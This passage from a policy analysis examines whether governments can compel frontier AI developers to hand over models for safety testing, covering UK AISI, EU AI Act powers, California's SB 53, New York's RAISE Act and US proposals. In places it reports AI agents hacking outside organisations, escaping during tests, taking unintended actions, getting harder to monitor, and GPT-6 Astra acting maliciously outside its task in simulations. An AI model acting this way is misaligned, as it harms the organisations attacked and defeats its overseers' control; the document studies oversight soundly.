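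About ten days later, Altman announced on X that OpenAI had been working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to give the institute early access to its next model. The institute announced the signed agreement at the end of August and tested o1 before its release that December. Altman described negotiations already under way, so the senators probably sped up the announcement more than the agreement. But they had asked a yes-or-no question about a specific future event, so outsiders could later check whether it happened.

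Another question in the same letter was much less effective. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Altman said the company was committed to at least that share. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because the company did not publish how much computing power it had or what it counted as safety work.

Witnesses at congressional hearings have mostly given opinions. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate panel that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Hearings help expose such changes because they put statements on the public record. As in Britain, companies have some say in who attends. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei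 to testify about a Chinese hacking campaign that had used Claude, and Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's red-teaming, appeared in December.

The big difference is that a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Ignoring one is a crime that carries between one month and a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying the committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. Commercial secrecy is not in itself a legal excuse, so a committee of Congress could demand the unredacted METR report that Byrne had to request. Because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all headquartered in the United States, a subpoena can reach people and documents that a British summons cannot.

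Committees hold the power to issue subpoenas, and in practice the majority party controls it, so a senator in the minority can usually only write letters. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone for contempt of Congress. A company that withheld information at the White House's request might face little risk of prosecution, because the prosecutors answer to the same president. Congress can sometimes go to court itself to enforce a subpoena.

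### How to ask about a model

Legal powers matter less than they might seem to when the witness is a minister who is willing to talk. Maynard's question about "all the models or some of the models" had no legal force, only the pressure of the occasion, but it got more out of Narayan than the carefully drafted written question of January. It was short, had no false premise to correct, and offered only two answers. It also followed directly from a claim the minister had just made, so refusing to answer would have looked like withdrawing the claim.

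Maynard could also have asked which models counted as "core", how long AISI had with them, and whether it tested the version that the public received. MPs could ask about all of this for one model at a time, starting with Claude Fable 5.2. They could ask whether AISI had access to it, when that access began, and whether Anthropic released the same version. Narayan might decline to give a running commentary, but a colleague of his told the Lords in the summer that AISI had tested the first Fable 5.

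## Laws that already bind developers

Narayan was describing British law when he told MPs that "we cannot stop those models". Most of those models are also sold in the European Union, California and New York, which have all passed laws on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act gives officials the right to examine a model themselves. The California and New York laws don't, but they let the state sue a developer that lies about its safety work or ignores its own published safety framework.

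### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that covers all the leading frontier models. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the rules cover any company placing such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

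The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying. The request must state a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer is still fully responsible if the answer is misleading.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do so when the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the developer's agreement.

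The Commission set out the practical details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the servers it runs on and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers were doing. AISI and CAISI are not publicly known to have had access this deep to any closed model.

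If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can use Article 93 to request changes that reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Offences include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, and refusing access to a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% cap to all of these offences. According to Lawfare, 3% of turnover for Google's parent, Alphabet, is more than €9 billion.

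A fine would take time because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Developers have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU delayed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, moved to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93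 or 101.

### Can the AI Office test a model before release?

Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. It refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and some other parts of the Act suggest that the Commission can, while others suggest that it cannot. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, nevertheless reported that it can.

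The main obstacle is Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before that point. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model, even if thousands of the developer's employees are using it.

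The Commission has some good arguments that the AI Act applies before a model's release. Developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. That duty would be odd if the Act had no effect until release, though a developer could answer that early notice only helps the AI Office prepare for the release. The Act also requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.

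The July regulation goes further by letting the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This appears to let the Commission stop a release, though a developer could challenge it in court. The Commission wrote the regulation under two articles that authorise it to set detailed procedures, and the developer could argue that it had given itself a new power instead.

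The AI Office can probably ask for a model before release, but a developer would have a reasonable case for refusing. The EU AI Act does not require developers to wait for the Office's approval before launching a model.

The Act also covers only models that developers place on the EU market. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to "a set of US organisations", so it could argue that it had not placed the model on that market. A limited release can therefore keep a model away from European regulators when early testing would be most useful.

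### The Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves most of the detail about testing to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies do not have to sign the code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

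Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, unless the model is similar to another that the developer has already shown to be safe enough, or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after making reasonable efforts, such as an open call for applicants. The evaluators don't have to come from a government.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, testers should also get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate period for most tests, far more than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. A signatory that used no outside evaluator has to explain why one of the exceptions applied.

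The explanation goes into a model report, which a signatory must give to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report covers how the developer assessed the risks, why it decided to release the model, and what outside evaluators found. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a day later than this extension would have allowed.

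These deadlines do not give the AI Office time to act before launch. A developer can send its report on the morning of the release and start selling the model that afternoon. The AI Office normally sees the report without redactions, so it learns more than the public does, but not necessarily sooner.

Breaking the Code would be evidence that a developer had failed in its duties under the Act, though it is not an offence in itself. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. That gives companies a reason to sign, and it means that part of a voluntary promise has legal consequences.

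### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled them "Simple request for information" and asked extra questions of developers whose models carry systemic risk. In EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple" request without being fined. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such exception, so an AI developer would be unwise to assume from the title that it can safely ignore a request.

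The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Probably fewer had to answer questions about safety, because Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the requests to more than 30 companies as concerning copyright, and the security requests as a separate set.

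The security questions went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had decided that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

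The Commission was investigating the two companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin thought the Act's research exemption covered such tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and neither company had planned the attacks.

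If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have trouble acting on the most alarming incidents of the year. It could still ask whether the companies' security was good enough for the models they had already released, and their answers may be useful even if it never issues a fine.

In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

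An open letter summarised in the same newsletter urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves. Their request suggests that the Commission had not yet used Article 92, and there is no public record of a formal evaluation or a fine.

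### How Europe got Mythos

In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that a different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing two of the strongest American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release. It got Mythos five months after Anthropic's first announcement in April, and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to share it.

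In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to press for access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined because of short notice. A Commission spokesperson then said that once the AI Office's powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

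The threat of these powers may have helped secure access, but Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, before the powers existed. In a statement quoted by Techzine, the Commission confirmed the access and credited "constructive collaboration", which does not suggest a legal order. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, then the latest version, and it is unclear which safeguards were switched on in the version it received.

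ENISA got both models after their release, while AISI had tested both beforehand without any legal powers. Expertise partly explains the difference. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while the AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A developer gains more from a tester that can find flaws it has missed, and a legal right to a model's weights is of limited use without people who know how to use them.

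### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

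A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They include a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or evading its developer's control. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks.

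The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". SB 53 does not require outside testing, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that nobody outside the company tested its model. The duty closely resembles the last clause of the Seoul commitments, but it has a deadline and a penalty.

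SB 53 also defines "deploy", which the Seoul text does not. Deploying means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could hardly have used that exception for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of unreleased models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. But neither the office nor any other Californian body can demand a model for testing.

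Only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Violations include publishing an inadequate report, failing to follow the published framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

SB 53 gives companies some incentive to write vague frameworks, because precise wording makes a violation easier to prove. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

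Developers can also change their frameworks without permission, though they have to publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. If a framework promises that a government institute will test every new model, the developer can remove that promise before the next release and would face awkward questions but probably no penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who passed them in early 2026. The amended law drops the ban on releases and is much closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

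California's law and New York's RAISE Act will both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their models. The RAISE Act also lets developers choose whether outsiders test a model. They must report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act's rules. The state's attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

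A company can write one set of documents for all three laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on SB 53, and has a section on independent external assessors. A developer that adopted something like it worldwide would give Californian officials a way to enforce commitments it had written for the EU.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
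|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Can officials demand the model? | Yes, though their right before release is disputed | No | No |
| Outside testing | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Developer must disclose how far it was involved | Not required |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release; full version sometimes 15 business days later | Public, by release | Public, by release |
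| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The federal government could override both state laws, but that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, not just an executive order. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI rules, though several proposals would do so.

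### If a developer lies about government testing

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $20 billion releases a model in the United States and Europe in February 2027. The developer states in its public report that AISI tested the model for two weeks before release and found that it gave little help with biological weapons, although AISI never had access to the model.

This is close to a clear violation of California law, because the developer had to disclose how far outsiders were involved in its assessments and gave a false answer. The statement is very likely material, since it concerns a catastrophic risk and a reader would care whether it was true. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, which a company of this size earns in about 26 minutes. The penalty could be higher if the court found several violations, for example because the developer had also broken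 a promise of government testing in its framework.

The developer's best defence would be an honest mistake, for example if AISI had tested an earlier version of the model and the person who wrote the report thought it was the same as the later one. That might count as good faith, but the developer would still have to show that the belief was reasonable. This would be hard to show if the company kept proper records of which version it sent to whom.

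New York could sue over the same report for up to $1 million, or $3 million if the developer had broken the law before.

The EU's maximum fine is far higher, at $600 million, but the Commission would have to do more to impose one because the AI Act has no general ban on false public statements about testing. If the developer repeated the claim in reply to a formal request under Article 91, the Commission could fine it for supplying misleading information alone. If the claim appeared only in the model report, the Commission would probably first send a formal request for the developer's correspondence with AISI. The developer would then have to admit the truth or commit a clearer offence.

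The developer may also have failed in its duty to evaluate the model properly if AISI was supposed to be the outside evaluator that the Code requires and no other outsider tested the model. The Commission could then demand access and run the missing test. It would be unlikely to impose the full $600 million fine for one false sentence, because fines have to be proportionate.

Under the Seoul commitments alone, the developer would have broken its promise to explain how governments are involved, but the commitments specify no consequence for that. AISI could contradict the claim, and newspapers and MPs would presumably then criticise the developer. But if ministers kept to their policy of not saying which models AISI has tested, the false claim might go uncorrected for months.

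Laws against misleading consumers and investors still apply to a company that has made only voluntary promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial claims, though it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. It would have to show that the misleading claim was likely to affect what consumers decided to buy, which is plausible for a chatbot but harder to show for a model sold mainly to businesses. Investors who bought shares because of a misleading claim might also sue.

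All of these laws depend on someone finding out that the claim was false. AISI's staff would know, as would some of the developer's employees. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report certain violations to the authorities, and the AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

The developer could avoid most of this trouble by writing truthfully that no government had tested its model. Only the EU would be likely to ask what testing the developer had arranged instead.

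## Proposals for compulsory access and the arguments over them

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model, but no British body can. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a British body to have that power in *Guardrails for growth*, the first report of its long-term inquiry into AI. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. Compulsory testing also has supporters in the United States, including Dario Amodei, whose company would be subject to it.

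### The Commons committee's proposal

The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and talented staff, and wants to protect both. But it objects that a voluntary arrangement lets a company withhold a model before release, stay silent about an incident, or go ahead when AISI's assessment is worse than its own. OpenAI came close to the last case when it released GPT-6 Astra while AISI was still investigating the model's attacks in simulations.

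The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, four of which bear directly on testing:

- No public body has a statutory right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify a developer's claims about safety.
- Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
- No public body can restrict or halt a model's deployment.

A right to examine models or a power to act on the findings would achieve little without the other. If AISI had a right of access to every model but nobody could act on its findings, it would be in much the same position as now, but with access to more models. A regulator that could stop a release but not examine the model would have to rely on the developer's evidence, which is usually what is in dispute.

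The duty to produce evidence would save the testers time. A developer has often worked with a model for months, while an outside tester may get only a few days. If the developer had to explain in advance why it thought the model was safe, the testers could spend those days attacking the weakest part of the argument.

Verification also requires more than access to a model. Google said Gemini 3 Pro had not materially changed between the version outsiders tested and the final one. Someone checking that claim would need both versions and probably the company's records, and might also need to question its engineers.

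Three of the other gaps fall outside an ordinary release. Controls on training and internal use are weak, incident reporting isn't compulsory, and there are too few safeguards when a developer publishes weights, which it can't take back. Two more gaps concern compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining gap, which the committee puts first, is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. This may be the hardest gap to fill. A regulator can't fairly block a model without such a standard, and experts do not agree on one. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Seoul commitments avoided the problem by letting each company set its own thresholds.

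### Why the regulator would be separate from AISI

The committee wants a regulator separate from AISI to enforce the rules, while AISI keeps measuring what models can do. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, because the committee insists that this decision belongs to a government accountable to Parliament.

Aviation offers a good precedent for separating technical experts from the regulator that enforces the rules. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but they were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the collection of reports the following year and still runs the system. Likewise, an engineer at OpenAI might be more willing to tell AISI about a weak filter if AISI could not fine the company for it.

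AISI also has a conflict of interest. In 2025 it helped OpenAI and Anthropic improve their safeguards through repeated rounds of testing. If it were the regulator too, it would have to judge whether defences it had helped to build were good enough.

However, separation only works if the two bodies agree on what AISI may pass on. Companies would soon treat AISI as the regulator's testing arm if it shared everything it learned, but if it shared nothing, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. One solution is to require the developer to report serious findings to the regulator, and have AISI report them only if the developer doesn't.

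The regulator would also need its own experts, and there aren't many. The committee warns that Britain can't manage AI safety unless the government assembles the right skills. If two public bodies compete for the same hundred or so people, both could easily end up weaker.

The committee does not think powers over models are enough, so it also recommends considering a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The general duty alone might encourage testing, because a developer that had refused AISI access would find it awkward to argue in court that it had done everything reasonable to prevent an accident.

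### The government's position

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that the government had stalled, and said the delay didn't help companies either, because they were preparing for heavy rules that might never come (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

That April an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before anyone developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that for the "vast majority" of AI systems the rules should apply where people use them, which left room for exceptions. Under this approach the medical regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This suits products with a definite purpose, but a model that can break into computers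 can do so for any customer in any industry, and no existing regulator is responsible for that.

Ministers became more open to legislation after AI agents attacked real organisations over the summer. In August Narayan still defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law. On 7 September he told Parliament in a written statement on the incidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), that agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, including in AISI's own tests. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber task that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

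The government rejected the most drastic proposal, a ban on superintelligence put forward by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for immediate action the day before, though mainly because of discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI.

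Narayan made his firmest statement on 12 October, when he said in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He did not say in the speech what would make a law necessary. He opened with the four factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little, and used them to argue that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the inspectors also had a legal right to enter any factory, and AISI has no comparable power.

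### The AISI letter and what followed

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, made the subject more urgent when they wrote to Burnham on 29 November. They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, partly because companies were using it to build their next models.

In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, the officials do not ask for a legal power, which is unsurprising because they answer to ministers. But the warning weakens the case for relying on tests just before release. If a model's most important use is building its successor inside the company, testers need access before that work begins. At that stage, the company has no launch to protect and less reason to invite them in.

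The four principles Burnham announced the next day echoed the committee's report on several points, as Byrne told him. They call for independent checks and quick reporting of incidents, but not for a right to demand a model or a power to stop one.

The Prime Minister's Office described the next steps in voluntary terms. Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's expertise. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

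The announcement promised one law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures could limit the damage from an attack by an AI model, but they would not require a developer to let anyone test the model before release.

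Legislation may also be too slow to keep up with frontier models. The government announced the bill in July 2024 and was still promising to pass it 28 months later. If a law on frontier models took that long, and the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, that length would be nearly 50 times greater by the time the law passed. Parliament could allow for the delay by putting the basic powers in an Act and leaving technical thresholds to regulations, which ministers can change much faster.

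By early December the government had neither replied to the committee nor introduced a bill on frontier models.

### Proposals in the United States

American law matters more to most frontier developers than any law Britain might pass. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials such as the code and weights.

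A developer that refused to take part could not release the model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. But the bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer could take part, receive an alarming result and still release the model. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that the draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed. Companies, by contrast, usually have to use a licensed auditor for their accounts, partly so that they can't shop around for a lenient one. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.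 Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies, which is close to Burnham's idea. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training as well as release. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

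The table compares these proposals with the voluntary scheme that Trump created in June.

| Measure | Testing | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 (in force) | Voluntary access for the government, for up to 30 days | None in the scheme itself |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy, for models above 10^26 calculations | No release unless the developer takes part |
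| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Government must prove imminent catastrophic risk in court |
| Amodei's plan | Compulsory outside testing, with evaluators inside companies | Government may block risky training |

The time limits measure different things. Under the June order, officials get at most 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with partners. Amodei's delay of 60 to 90 days would apply to using a model for research, and could cover a model that the company never meant to release. Under the European code, 20 business days is enough for most tests.

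The triggers also differ. A threshold based on training computation is easy to check, and developers know early on whether they will cross it, but it will miss a small model that is unusually good at biology. The June order instead uses a direct measure of ability, though only in hacking. Someone has to test a model before it's clear whether the order covers it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Transformer judged after the midterm elections that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*.

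### Who has to prove what

The most important choice in any of these laws may be who wins when the evidence is unclear. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out malicious actions outside its task in 12% of runs of one simulation. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have had to persuade a judge that this amounted to an imminent catastrophe. They would almost certainly have failed, because the attacks were simulated and clearer instructions nearly eliminated them.

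If the law had instead required the developer to show that the model was safe enough, OpenAI would have had to explain why its new monitor would catch such attacks outside a simulation. OpenAI might have succeeded, but the model would have stayed unreleased while the company did the extra work.

Neither developers nor the government should obviously bear the burden of proof for every model. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm, so a strict burden on developers could block almost every release. A strict burden on the government would make its power to delay releases nearly useless, because a catastrophe rarely looks imminent until it is too late to prevent. A sensible compromise would let the regulator impose a short delay on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for a long one. Britain could do this without much legal novelty, because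 its courts usually review whether a regulator acted lawfully and reasonably and don't remake the decision themselves.

### The case for a legal power

Supporters of compulsory access can point to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The Cabinet Office responded that the two were still collaborating closely. A promise to cooperate does little to secure access if a company can refuse and keep the benefits of being a good partner.

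An opponent of compulsory access could reply that the voluntary system worked well for most of 2026 and that the government restored access by diplomacy. That is a fair point, since the known refusals involve very few models. But those models were powerful enough for the US government to want them first, so they were the ones Britain most needed to test. Ministers also refuse to say which models AISI receives, so outsiders can't tell how rare refusals are.

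A law would also be fairer to the companies that cooperate. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day. One gives AISI 20 business days before launch and fixes the problems AISI finds, while the other launches immediately. The first loses four weeks of sales and may not cooperate again. If the law made both wait, neither would lose customers to the other by waiting.

Compulsion can't remove every threat to access. In July the Commons science committee cited American restrictions on new models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. A British statute would not bind the White House, but it would make it illegal for a company to refuse access. An American official who wanted a company to refuse would have to ask it openly to break British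 law, or find another way to block access.

### Would companies stop helping?

AISI's best work has depended on help that a law can't easily compel. OpenAI's engineers built special access for the testers and met them about once a week. A company acting under orders could supply a log-in and the legally required documents, then answer every question through its lawyers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. Its reliance on voluntary help is probably the main reason.

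The EU's experience suggests that the danger is real but limited. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice and have given models to its cybersecurity agency, though slowly in the case of Mythos. The EU's legal powers did not lead either company to stop working with the American and British institutes.

Companies would still have reasons to help AISI under a British law. AISI finds flaws that they have missed, and a company that cooperated early would be less likely to face a formal order. The law should probably leave the present agreements in place and let the regulator compel access when those agreements fail. The regulator would have to be willing to use this power occasionally, because the threat of an order loses its effect if companies don't believe it.

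### Would companies leave Britain out?

Technology companies sometimes withhold products because of local law. In May 2023 Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories but not to the EU, where regulators had questions about privacy. Bard launched there two months later. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British customers, reportedly because the government had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data.

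Both companies withheld as little as they could. Google returned after making some changes, and Apple kept selling phones. Letting AISI test a model for a few weeks is also a much smaller concession than the one Apple was reportedly asked to make. AISI already tests most of these models, so a law requiring it would add little burden for a company that now cooperates.

The objection is stronger when a company is under pressure to launch. If a rival is days away from releasing a similar model, a developer might launch everywhere else and delay its British release. British firms would then lack the best tools for finding security flaws in their software, while attackers abroad could use those tools against them. The regulator could reduce this risk by working to a fixed deadline, after which the developer could release the model unless the regulator had found a specific problem.

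Parliament could also require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to provide access to all its new frontier models, wherever it releases them. A company could then no longer avoid the requirement by limiting a launch to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. But American officials would object to Britain claiming a right to examine models that nobody in Britain could buy.

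### How far can British law reach?

The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain has already had trouble enforcing its Online Safety Act against a foreign company. The act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. In October 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan, which says it has no presence in Britain, refused to pay.

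The big developers would find a British order harder to ignore than 4chan did, though they could fight it in court. They have offices, staff and customers in Britain, some want government contracts, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. The law would place the greatest burden on the company with the most research in London, which is a perverse result if it encourages that company to move the research elsewhere.

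Britain has the least influence over Chinese developers of open-weight models. It can't force them to share a model before release, so it would need an agreement with China to get early access. Once the weights are released, AISI can download them, and the regulator might be able to place duties on British companies that host such models.

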